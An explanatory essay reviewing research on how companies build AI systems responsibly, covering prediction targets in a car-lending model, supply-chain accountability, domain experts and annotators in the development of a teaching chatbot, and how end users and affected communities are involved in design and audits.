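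Passi and Barocas think that either version could be the fairer one, depending on whether the priority is to give borrowers more opportunities or to counteract dealers' biases. The case for the cut-off seems weaker, because a biased dealer could still turn down anyone CarCorp sent. But the choice was at least worth discussing, and neither team explicitly debated the ethics of the system. They could have done so at several points:

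| Choice | A question about fairness |
|---|---|
| A good lead is one the dealer can finance | Is the loan good for the borrower too? |
| Predict each dealer's decisions | Did dealers treat some groups unfairly in the past? |
| Predict credit scores instead | Do the scores reflect some groups' ability to repay less accurately? |
| Set the cut-off at 500 | Whom had dealers financed below 500, and what happens to them now? |
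| Add tax data by zip code | Should a person's chances depend on their neighbours' incomes? |

Several of these questions reflect Passi and Barocas's general point about prediction targets. A target may be more common, less accurately recorded, or harder to predict from the available data in some groups than in others. Inaccurate records, which Amsterdam's outside adviser had warned about, are especially awkward because the usual tests don't reveal them. A model that uses biased arrest records as a measure of crime will still score well when the test data contain the same bias.

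*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a simple check of whether a target predicts other outcomes it should be related to. CarCorp could have checked whether a score above 500 predicted approval at the few dealers who reported their decisions, and whether it did so equally well for different groups. This would have shown how well the score approximated dealers' decisions, but not whether those decisions were a good thing to predict.

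The earlier checks for bias that Deng and colleagues found in recent studies would probably have raised some of the questions in the table, but perhaps not the first, because a team can examine its data carefully without asking whom the project is supposed to benefit.

CarCorp is only one case, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. Because the project stopped, we don't know how either version would have affected borrowers. But the fieldwork shows how a choice with consequences for borrowers could look like a data-cleaning problem to the people making it.

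### Street lighting and the backlog

Nobody at CarCorp raised a concern about fairness, so there was none to overrule. Varanasi and Goyal heard about a different situation in their 2022 interviews. It involved a technical programme manager at a service company that built machine-learning models for clients in the energy sector. One of the company's projects was a model to automate street lighting.

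After the team had received the data and started on the model, it argued for putting safety first. It wanted to optimise the model for areas with higher crime rates, where it was particularly anxious to avoid blackouts. The client cared more about efficiency and replied that these areas would also have a lot of vandalism. If they got priority, the client argued, people would damage the lights again and repairs would pile up.

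The team's request went into a backlog of unassigned tasks, and the team stopped pursuing it. The company's clients had repeatedly given its responsible AI proposals low priority or taken an extremely long time to approve them, and the team eventually gave up on such work altogether.

The client's argument was partly a prediction that people would soon break the repaired lights again. Maintenance records might have shown whether this was true, but Varanasi and Goyal do not mention anyone checking. The rest was a value judgement, because even if the prediction was right, someone had to decide whether residents of a high-crime area should have less reliable lighting because other people damaged it. The residents had an obvious interest in that decision, but they don't appear in the account.

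The backlog also meant that the client did not have to refuse. A refusal would have given the team a decision to challenge and perhaps a reason to record. When a request is left waiting, it is hard to tell when the answer has become no, and a supplier that wants to keep the client has little incentive to press for a decision.

The team might have done better to raise safety before it started building, by proposing a measure of success that included outages in high-crime areas. The client would then have had to accept or reject that measure, and might have rejected it just as firmly. The only account comes from the supplier's side, and the client might describe what happened as an ordinary engineering decision about limited repair crews.

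### Who sets the objective

People affected by a system, such as residents or borrowers, seem to be absent from most discussions of what it is for. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and none described working out a system's objective with its intended users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said that management had set the objective, either in their own organisation or in the customer's, and they often found this process unclear. Three had used the views of outside stakeholders to check whether the objective was worth pursuing. This is useful, but it only lets those stakeholders comment on an objective that others have proposed.

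Ten interviews can't show that nobody sets objectives jointly, but people this interested in involving stakeholders should have been more likely than most to know of an example. Some of the survey's respondents disliked the usual arrangement, and one wanted to work with stakeholders towards an objective from the early phases.

A client's power over the objective can also help promote a value such as explainability, which means making a model's results understandable to people. Deng and colleagues report that work on explainability gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it. They cite Schor and colleagues (2024), who examined designers and transparency standards, and Gutierrez Lopez and Halford's *Explaining Machine Learning Practice* (2024), which draws on ethnographic research with a large financial services company. Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed practitioners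 for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability* (2024). According to the review, those in Germany described formal requirements for explainability that came partly from clients and partly from regulation, risk management and company ethics policies.

Practitioners can persuade managers more easily by pointing to customer demand than by arguing that responsible AI will eventually pay off. A manager who doubts that trust brings in revenue can still understand that a particular customer wants an explanation feature. The team that argued for safer street lighting had no customer asking for it.

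The difference probably lies in who benefits. A bank that buys a credit model may want explanations because its own staff have to defend the model's decisions to regulators and applicants. In the lighting project, the safety proposal would mainly have benefited residents, while the client expected to pay for repairs. If this is right, clients will ask for transparency and privacy more reliably than for fairness to people they don't serve or answer to. The studies don't test this, but comparing what the same clients ask for across several values would help to.

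When a client demands explainability, the team still has to ask whom the explanation is for. Gutierrez Lopez and Halford found many different explanations of machine learning in use within a single company. An explanation that satisfies a risk department may be useless to someone who has been refused a loan.

### Products built from other firms' models and data

At CarCorp, the people who chose the target, the data and the cut-off all worked for the same corporate group and could talk to one another. Many teams now build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company, and add data and software from other suppliers. These teams are in effect clients too, but they may have had no part in deciding what the model was for.

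In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see of its supply chain. A company may know its direct supplier and its direct customer but little about the firms beyond them. Deng and colleagues say that interviews with practitioners documented this limited visibility, whereas *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the 2023 paper as conceptual work. It is safer to treat the horizon as an explanation of how responsibility gets lost than as a measurement of how often this happens.

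Deng and colleagues, drawing on Cobbe and colleagues and on a 2025 study of AI supply chains by Hopkins and colleagues, explain that the developer of a foundation model may not have data on how people use the finished product. The company that makes the product has those data, but may know little about the design decisions inside the model. This split in information can obstruct even a well-intentioned bias audit, because the company that wants to test the system may need sensitive user data that another company holds.

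System prompts are instructions that a company gives a language model in addition to whatever the user types. According to *Position is Power* (2025), several organisations in a chain can each add their own, and these can significantly change the model's behaviour, but each organisation sees only what it has added. Suppose a client asks for a recruitment assistant that treats applicants equally. The team building it can write this into its own prompt and test the results, but if the results are biased, the team may not be able to tell whether the cause is its own wording, another company's instructions or the model's training.

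*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that ends up using a system may not hear about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when different suppliers' products work together, so nobody could have found it by examining a single component. A client can try to address the first problem by requiring disclosure in the contract. The third requires someone to test the assembled system under realistic conditions, so the client and the team need to agree early on who will do and pay for this testing.

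They also need to agree on what happens after something goes wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating people for it and preventing it. It applies these distinctions to a healthcare example in three simplified markets, and argues that a company's position and power in the supply chain affect both the likelihood of harm and the response. The firm that deals with the client can perhaps switch off a faulty feature within the hour, but correcting the underlying model may depend on a much larger supplier, for whom this firm is one of thousands of customers.

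There is still little evidence on how companies handle these negotiations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* finds that research has documented little about the relationships between the firms involved, and few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed deal with supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems fairer than leaving all of it with the organisation at the end of the chain, but someone would have to find out what each company knew, and suppliers often keep that information confidential.

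## Bringing in domain experts and data annotators

A team that builds on another company's general-purpose model still has to find out what a good answer looks like in its own field. Doctors, teachers and farmers know this about their work but have written little of it down. Developers therefore ask domain experts for material such as examples of good work, data labels, or criteria for scoring a model's output. This material also reflects the experts' professional values, because a teacher who marks a piece of advice as good is also taking a position on how to treat students.

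### A chatbot that gives teaching advice

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team involved domain experts. Szymanski joined a development team at a private American university from June to August 2025 and observed it for 70.8 hours over 12 weeks. Its three developers were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on problems in the classroom. The domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching and learning centre who already gave such advice in person. A scholar at the centre set the requirements, so someone from the profession decided what the system was for. As a member of the team, Szymanski saw decisions take shape, but also occasionally helped run the sessions with experts.

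The team first looked for "gold standard" conversations, examples of good advice for training the model and checking its answers. The centre held consultations every day, but recording them might have changed what lecturers said or discouraged them from coming. Asking for consent would also have been extra work for a centre that saw no direct benefit. The project manager decided not to press for recordings, so the centre's concern for its clients' privacy prevailed and the team went without its most realistic source of data.

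The developers then recorded staged consultations, but could find only four people with teaching experience to take part. The transcripts were full of hesitations and very short replies, took a lot of work to clean, and did not resemble the way people type to a chatbot. Finally, the developers built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer, asked for help and followed up on the answer. They paid 18 experts by the hour to reply in writing whenever it suited them, and collected over 130 dialogues.

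The software engineer preferred these to real conversations because people tended to write more and there was no filler to remove. That makes sense for training a chatbot, but in a consultation a short reply may be meant to let a worried lecturer go on talking, and cleaning the transcript removes it. The experts felt that what they typed did not fully convey their deeper reasoning about teaching.

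The experts' dialogues were good enough for testing the model but too few and too similar for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The team therefore used data augmentation, which means creating artificial examples from real ones. It generated 1,000 dialogues that imitated the structure and tone of the originals, about seven for each original. Nobody had time to evaluate the artificial dialogues directly, so the developers looked only at the output of the model trained on them.

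This solved the shortage, but any variety missing from the experts' dialogues now had to come from the language model that wrote the new ones. If that model copied a consultant's manner but gave poor advice, the chatbot could learn that advice before any consultant had seen it.

### Criteria for a machine to apply

The team also needed to know whether the chatbot's advice was any good. Having experts read every answer would have cost too much, so the developers used a language model as a judge to score conversations against written criteria. They planned for experts to set the standard and the model to apply it as often as necessary. Szymanski and colleagues cite research in which automated scores matched human preferences fairly well under certain conditions, but also evidence that judging models have the same biases as the models they assess and can miss subtle errors.

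The developers drafted the first criteria themselves from online advice about good practice, but found them too generic. The project manager guessed that these criteria would get the team to about six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. After an introduction to the project and the judge, the experts edited the draft in a shared document. They then compared the judge's scores with their own opinions of the same answers, and tried the chatbot.

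When the experts disagreed with scores, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. They made only minor edits because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. Trying the chatbot revealed some usability problems but led to no major changes to the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues call this co-development, which somewhat overstates the experts' role, since the developers had written the draft and the experts mostly corrected it.

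The team asked experts to score the chatbot's answers, but the work proved too tedious. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole text, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason. The developers took over the scoring because they thought the workshops had taught them roughly how an expert would score. They also rewrote the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. But the technical lead found that adding to the instructions could change the scores, and when the judge gave no justification, nobody could tell why.

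The way the team chose among its criteria is more worrying. The developers were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and if most of the scores on a criterion were perfect, they thought it might not be important and tried another. This is a sensible way to tell two models apart but a poor way to choose professional standards, because a standard that both models nearly always meet, such as respecting a lecturer's confidences, may be very important when a model breaks it. The experts had stopped scoring by this stage, so they had little opportunity to object.

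### What the experts thought of the work

Even the simulator, which let experts work at their own pace, was tiring. One expert got through two or three dialogues in 15 to 20 minutes before the problems began to repeat, and looked for the more interesting ones to stay engaged. This may have left routine problems underrepresented in the data. A language model had earlier rated the simulator's questions as good to excellent, on criteria that included the breadth of lecturers' concerns. Scoring each dialogue separately would miss repetition between dialogues, which may explain the high rating.

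In the workshops, experts repeatedly judged the chatbot instead of the criteria. One took a while to remember that the language model was evaluating the chatbot and the experts were evaluating the criteria. Many had never taken part in such a session, and one wanted to see the criteria beforehand to connect them with their own work. The language model's role as judge became clearer once the experts saw sample scores with explanations. Szymanski and colleagues point out that people who don't understand how a team will apply their knowledge may contribute to something they wouldn't fully approve of.

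Some consultants already had doubts. One said they were giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though the developers were trying to take their job. Most were confident that a chatbot could not do the whole job, because lecturers sometimes bring consultants problems that could damage their careers and need someone who will keep those problems confidential. They were less sure what would happen to the knowledge they had handed over. The team used that knowledge within the agreed terms, but after augmentation and fine-tuning it was hard to trace any of the chatbot's advice to the person who had supplied it.

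Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that specify whether a contribution will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and agreements that limit its use, for example to one organisation. They also suggest that experts review artificial data and receive credit or even shared rights in the results. A team would need to settle these terms before training starts, since it can't easily remove one expert's advice from a trained model.

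The experts had several reasons for taking part anyway, including curiosity and pay. A self-described AI sceptic thought it was good to include a range of opinions. Another expert expected that meeting the tool's designers would make them more credible when recommending it to lecturers. Above all, the experts trusted their university and said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a commercial product, so a company that offered the same workshops and hourly pay would still lack this advantage.

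### The deskilling argument

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, give a much harsher account of how developers treat experts. They interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings, where domain experts such as farmers and radiologists play a large part in collecting data. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan conclude that developing AI this way deskills local experts for the benefit of the machine.

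Most of this does not fit InstructAI. Its developers admitted that they knew little about teaching, paid for the experts' time and stopped recording consultations when the recording threatened the centre's work. When scoring proved tedious, they did it themselves and did not complain about the experts. But the experts' tasks became narrower. Before Szymanski arrived, the team had interviewed several consultants and held a workshop to sketch the chatbot's features. Over the summer, experts answered made-up questions and corrected a list of criteria.

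So a team can narrow an expert's role simply because it is short of time and needs data in a particular format, without any contempt for the expert. Deskilling also commonly means losing skills, but the case doesn't show that anyone did, and 12 weeks would be too short to tell. Status probably explains much of the difference in treatment, since the consultants were colleagues at the same university and the project needed their centre's support.

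This narrow use of experts is common in published research. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems, which they found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". They counted how often experts contributed to each phase of development:

| Phase | Times experts took part |
|---|---|
| Collecting or labelling data | 44 |
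| Evaluating the system, for example as trial users | 26 |
| Building a representation of knowledge, such as a map of causes | 20 |
| Other algorithm design | 15 |
| Testing accuracy | 15 |
| Choosing variables | 4 |
| Problem formulation | 4 |

Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase. An expert who joins only to label data has no say in how the client and the team framed the problem.

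In 51 of the papers, the researchers gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert, and in 29 Díaz and Smith could not find an obvious definition in the context either. Where they could, the definition was usually based on education or profession. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. An earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (Díaz and Smith, 2023), explains that even "medical expert" may be too vague, because a reader can't tell whether the person was a cardiologist or an ophthalmologist, or how long they had practised.

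The omission affects values as well as accuracy, because experts from different communities can label the same material differently. A team that writes only "expert" hides which community's experts it chose. Szymanski and colleagues are more specific, reporting that the workshops brought together consultants, education researchers and professors with classroom experience. Díaz and Smith's counts cover research papers, some from the 1990s, so company practice today may be better or worse.

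### Finding experts who can help

InstructAI's developers could find their consultants in one centre, and the consultants' job was to give advice. This probably helped the developers a great deal, judging by *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024). The paper draws on four years of fieldwork at a multinational fashion company and compares two AI projects that shared a group of developers. These developers needed the knowledge of people such as store managers, finance managers and the staff who allocate stock, but had no authority to demand their time. They obtained that knowledge in one project but not in the other.

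The developers did better on the project where it was clear whose task they were trying to improve, the task was central to those people's jobs, and everyone did it in much the same way. They knew whom to ask, and a few people could tell them most of what they needed. If every store manager handles a task differently, no single manager can explain it. The same developers worked on both projects, so their skills can't explain the difference, though the projects could have differed in many other ways. Narayanan and colleagues add that some experts can't put what they know into words, and that others may hold it back for fear that the tool will replace them.

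These findings suggest that AI projects will go most smoothly on tasks that professionals already agree how to do. When professionals disagree, a team has more to learn about their values but will have more trouble learning it.

Money and timetables can also keep experts out. Deng and colleagues report that participants in two studies, by Hine and Barnaghi (2024) and by Hopkins and colleagues (2025), had tried to involve domain experts in evaluating models. The teams responsible for ethics were keen to include the experts, but the timetables did not match and the recruitment budget was too small. Hine's research concerned smart care, which uses connected devices and AI to support people's health. *Emergent Everyday Ethics in Infrastructures for Smart Care, 2021-2022*, a dataset from that research, contains interviews with 14 pairs of service users and carers and 12 researchers and developers,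 but only four health-care professionals. It therefore has far more information about how developers see these collaborations than about what would make it easier for a nurse or doctor to join one.

In every health-care study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy and compliance rules made it difficult for developers to share internal data with clinicians, so a clinician may have to judge a system without seeing the data it learned from. Doctors and pharmacists also rarely had time for several sessions. Privacy was an obstacle at the teaching centre too, where it kept the developers away from real consultations.

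### Medical and commercial priorities

Clinicians who do find the time may disagree with a company about what the product is for. For *Integrating ethics in AI development*, Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 people with experience of AI in health care between October 2021 and April 2022, most of them in Switzerland, Germany and Britain. Thirteen had a medical background, 12 worked in ethics and nine were technical specialists.

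Some of the experts saw a conflict between economic incentives and the interests of doctors and patients. They thought developers often began with the technology and then looked for a medical use. One medical expert said developers wanted to use AI and asked others to supply the problems. A technical expert explained that a model could accurately predict that a patient will die within a week and still be of little use, because the warning comes too late. Doctors would want to know when the patient's condition starts to deteriorate. Another expert imagined a model with an almost perfect overall score that failed on all the Black patients.

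A bioethicist worried about cases in which several treatments are reasonable and the patient has a legitimate preference. If the software names one treatment as the best, doctors may gradually pressure patients to accept it. More accurate predictions would not solve this problem, since it concerns who gets to choose. Several interviewees also feared that developers systematically leave out patients' views, and a doctor on the project team can't fully make up for that.

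Deng and colleagues somewhat overstate this study's findings when they cite it as evidence that collaboration between companies and health-care experts often reveals tensions between commercial and medical priorities. The interviewers asked about AI in health care in general and used invented scenarios, so the answers show what experts worry about rather than actual clashes.

In later studies from health care and finance, Deng and colleagues found more practitioners whose job explicitly includes working with domain experts to explain a model's results. This regular contact gives experts a chance to raise other concerns. But a doctor who helps explain a product's advice may still have no influence over whether the company sells it.

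### Social-good projects outside the West

Profit was less of an issue in the eight projects that *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* covers, because non-profit organisations ran all of them and charged users nothing. In six, a non-governmental organisation handled the work on the ground and a technology company the technical work. The projects operated in seven countries and 18 languages. One gave advice to about 15,000 farmers, another sent health information to about 350,000 women, and a third translated court judgments.

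Besides supplying data, domain experts on these projects told developers what users needed, organised the system's introduction and watched how it affected people's work. They had to stay involved because what counted as a correct or trustworthy answer depended on the field. The researchers found that people's work in selecting material, adapting the system and checking its output mattered more for safe and effective results than technical expertise alone.

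The researchers chose only projects that already had active users, so their findings show how successful projects worked, but not whether projects that neglected their experts were more likely to fail. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the systems, although a colleague with fewer connections to the participants did the interviews.

The projects took place in settings much like those Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan studied, but the experts' position looks far better. This doesn't refute the earlier account, because most of the seven experts had at least ten years' experience, and the farmers and health workers who collected data or tried out the systems might have described the collaboration differently.

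### What annotators notice

Data annotators label the examples that a team uses to train or test a model. Annotators and domain experts differ partly in status. InstructAI's consultants produced training examples for hourly pay, and Díaz and Smith cite research that treats annotators as experts because of their lived experience.

Annotators go through the data item by item, so they may be the first to notice that an instruction doesn't fit the data. Suppose the guidelines tell them to mark a word as abusive, and one annotator knows that people in her neighbourhood use it affectionately. If she follows the guidelines, the model may learn to flag her neighbours' ordinary conversations.

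According to Deng and colleagues, such observations rarely reach the people who make decisions about the system. Annotators often work for outside vendors or through online platforms, with tight deadlines and little direct contact with the AI team. They have few ways to question guidelines even when they spot a bias, and they often lack training to look for fairness or safety problems. A team that builds on another company's model is even less likely to hear from them.

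Earlier studies found that practitioners regarded annotation as low-prestige work and overlooked annotators' skills and emotional well-being. Conditions were especially poor in the Global South. Kapania and colleagues' *A hunt for the snark* (2023), which Deng and colleagues say combined surveys and interviews, found that practitioners were increasingly aware that a dataset needs a diverse group of annotators. Diversity makes it more likely that someone will recognise when a word is used affectionately. But if the team settles every disagreement by majority vote, that person's label will still be discarded if most annotators disagree with it.

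Some practitioners have begun to write internal guidelines on fair pay and working conditions. Several teams have tried new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators. Deng and colleagues present this as a recent shift, but the evidence for a trend is weak. They cite the same two studies for the changes teams have tried as for the earlier poor treatment, and one of their two sources for the guidelines dates from 2020. Better communication would help most in getting annotators' observations to the team, since higher pay doesn't give the annotator in the example anyone to tell about the word.

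## Involving end users and affected communities

Domain experts and annotators work on the system, but its users and the other people it affects usually take part only if someone invites them. Those who are invited can have a lot of influence or very little. For example, a bank might ask customers whether a screen is easy to read, or it might let them decide whether to use a model to assess their loan applications at all.

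### Being consulted and having a say

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about public planning, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give to citizens. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups. The examples below apply it to a city that wants to use a model to make decisions about its residents:

| Rung | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents run the project and hire the developers |
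| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents can veto the model |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The city and residents must agree on major decisions |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents sit on an advisory committee, but the city decides |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The city asks residents for their opinions |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The city publishes a description of the model |
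| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The city holds meetings to cure residents of their distrust |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The city recruits residents to a committee to advertise their support |

On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, residents share in decisions only from the sixth rung up. On the rungs just below, they can hear about a plan and comment on it, but the city is free to ignore them. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could influence Smart Check but not stop it, was on the fifth rung.

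Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, sorted the methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned into Arnstein's three groups, with citizens' juries under citizen power, user testing and workshops under tokenism, and surveys under non-participation. This is a rough guide at best, because the same method can give people a lot of power or none. A citizens' jury hears evidence and reaches a verdict, but if the company can disregard that verdict, it has only consulted the jury. A survey would give people real power if the company promised to follow the result.

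*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed scheme, based on why a project needs participation, which decisions are open, who takes part and in what form. For each of these, participants' power can range from being consulted to owning the process, so a community might choose its own representatives but have little influence over the model. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should aim for ownership. This seems sensible, since people don't need a veto over minor choices such as the wording of a button, though they have good reason to want one over a model that could label them as suspected fraudsters.

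### Whom companies involve

Of the 29 organisations whose official guidance Kallina and colleagues read, 26 gave sharing power as a reason to involve stakeholders. In the survey of practitioners, which probably ran in 2023, 11% said they involved stakeholders to give more influence to the people a system affects. Far more wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

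Typical end users took part in 58% of projects and domain experts in 23%. Although 32% of respondents said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% involved such people. The general public took part in 4% of projects, although 28% of respondents said their system affected the public. Respondents most often said that the development team, senior executives and the legal team decided whom to involve. Only 9% named user researchers, who probably know the most about how to involve people.

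The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). A team can only run these once it has something to show, and by then it has usually chosen what to predict, which data to use and how to measure success. The team can quickly rewrite a message that confuses testers, but if they object to the prediction target, it may need new data, a new model and the client's agreement. Eight of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that most outside involvement came late. Earlier involvement usually consisted of a few consultations with a small number of people.

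### Does being affected make a difference?

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no statistically significant difference for any group and concluded that involvement did not depend on impact. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Group | Involved, where respondents expected an effect | Involved, where they did not | p-value |
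|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 0.101 |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) | 0.375 |
| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) | 0.113 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there is no real link. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05, and lower still when they run several tests. But a p-value above that threshold doesn't show that there is no link, especially with so few cases.

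Only five respondents had involved the general public, and three of them were among the 37 who expected their system to affect it. If there were no link between expecting an effect and involving the public, at least three of the five would fall in that group by chance about 14% of the time, and at least four about 2% of the time. Because a single respondent can change the result this much, it is weak evidence that no link exists. In all three rows, practitioners involved a group more often when they expected an effect on it, so there may well be a modest link.

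Eight respondents' answers are also hard to interpret. They had involved affected non-users but did not list them among the people their system affected. They may have misread the question, or they may have consulted these people and concluded that the system would not affect them. If many respondents misread the question, a real link would be harder to detect.

The claim that companies rarely involve affected communities doesn't depend on this test. Of the 37 respondents who expected an effect on the general public, 34 did not involve it, and of the 42 who expected an effect on non-users, 36 did not involve them. These counts may slightly understate how often the public was involved, because 30% of the systems were products for the public, and some respondents may have counted participants from the public as end users.

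Regulation seems to bring in more experts, but not more of the public. In regulated industries, 17% of respondents involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 2% elsewhere. Respondents in regulated industries also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but this difference was not significant after Kallina and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Hardly anyone in either group involved the general public.

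### How much authority participants receive

Projects that describe themselves as participatory might be expected to give people more power. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 published projects of this kind, from universities, companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations:

| What the project offered stakeholders | Projects |
|---|---|
| Influence on the user interface | 80 |
| Influence on the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
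| Influence on the model, such as its inputs, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| The option of ruling out AI | 0 |
| More than one session with the same people | 18 |
| Involvement throughout the project | 3 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often based on what they assumed about people's backgrounds. No project team asked participants early on how the process itself should work.

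The zero in the table partly results from how Delgado and colleagues chose the projects. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures are more informative. Most of the projects only consulted people, even though they set out to be participatory and many had academic researchers who did not have to sell a product.

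During the COVID-19 pandemic, Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, three of them from industry. The interviewees wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time and money. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Another had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and regretted leaving out the groups the project was supposed to benefit.

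Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation is not always better than none. It can take people's time and give them nothing in return, or make a decision look as if it had public support. A company that has held a workshop may also feel less need to do more. A two-hour session can still be worthwhile if the team is open about what it can change and later tells participants what it did with their comments.

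### Obstacles inside commercial laboratories

Groves and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, but few could describe projects of their own. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, generally domain experts.

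One obstacle to participatory work was the resources it requires. A company has to build a relationship with a community before needing anything from its members, and the benefits are hard to measure. One interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but expected the company to prioritize other research, such as making language models more truthful. Many practitioners also had no training in social science or experience working with community groups.

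It was often unclear who was responsible for participation. Someone would organise an activity when a design problem came up, and other teams might never hear about it. Employees received little recognition for this work, and some were too overworked to find colleagues who had done it before. Because companies might regard their methods as commercially valuable or worry about bad publicity, they also had little reason to publish what they had learned, so other companies had to start from scratch.

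Interviewees also worried about exploiting people. One described how a company could talk to a few Black people, hear that a product was fine and declare itself fair. Some critics call this "participation washing", using a show of participation to improve a company's image. The worry is justified, but it can become a reason to involve no one. Paying people properly and telling them which decisions are still open would address at least part of the problem.

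Products without a defined context caused a different problem. People can say what they think of a tool that sorts job applications, because they can imagine applying for the job. A general-purpose language model might write their child's homework or help their doctor, and it is hard to have a useful discussion about so many uses at once. One company brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general. An interviewee recalled that the discussion lacked focus and that the company did not find it useful.

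### Users as auditors

Giving people a system to try makes the discussion more concrete. In an algorithm audit, people repeatedly give a system inputs and examine its outputs for problems such as bias. Specialists usually run these audits, but they may not recognise an insult in a language they don't speak. In 2021, Twitter held a contest in which outsiders looked for bias in the program it used to crop images.

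*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners from nine companies who had asked users to help audit algorithms. Ten of them had also run tests within their own teams, but found that a small group of developers overlooked too much. One white team auditing a recommendation system had invented profiles of typical stakeholders, some of them Black artists, but a member of the team realised that these were "still basically what we imagined based on our understanding".

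Users also helped practitioners decide what a fair result would be. A recommendation system should perhaps offer a diverse selection, but people disagree about what counts as diverse. The team also has to understand why someone finds a recommendation stereotypical before it can fix the problem.

Some practitioners used the results to persuade colleagues. Five said they wanted quotations from users partly for this purpose, and one found that business owners took users' bad experiences more seriously than graphs. This gives users some influence, but only through an employee who chooses which quotations to pass on.

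A company with 10 to 50 employees was building a system to predict who would donate to a client institution, using a database of mostly rich white people. After talking to earlier donors from minority backgrounds who were missing from the database, the team realised that the data favoured privileged groups, and changed both the problem formulation and its plan for developing the models. The practitioner who described this was a senior director, and that seniority and the company's small size probably made the changes easier. A user researcher at a large company could hear the same thing from users but have no authority to change the project.

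Larger audits need a way to combine people's reports. A majority vote can exclude minority views, as it can among annotators, and Deng and colleagues point out that this may hide the bias the audit is meant to find. Practitioners also had trouble finding people with the relevant experience and guiding them without passing on the team's blind spots.

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found little evidence from before 2022 that practitioners involved end users in responsible AI work, but a growing amount from 2023 onwards. Companies now ask users to help with audits and with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some companies' formal audits also include problems that users have reported to customer service.

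End users and affected communities are still mostly involved indirectly and late. User researchers pass on what users said, often after the team has finished the main features. Customer-service channels are rarely set up to collect concerns about fairness or safety, and restrictions on collecting demographic data make it harder to find people from particular groups. Managers may also be reluctant to show outsiders an experimental feature. Audit participants can find more faults than before, but the company still decides which ones to fix.

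### Public input on how models behave

OpenAI has tried asking the public about rules for its general-purpose models. Its Model Spec sets out how it wants these models to behave. OpenAI said that the February 2025 update, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), used outside feedback. It was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. This is more specific than asking people what they think of AI, so it avoids some of the vagueness that Groves and colleagues' interviewees complained about.

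OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how the company's models should behave. Their views largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

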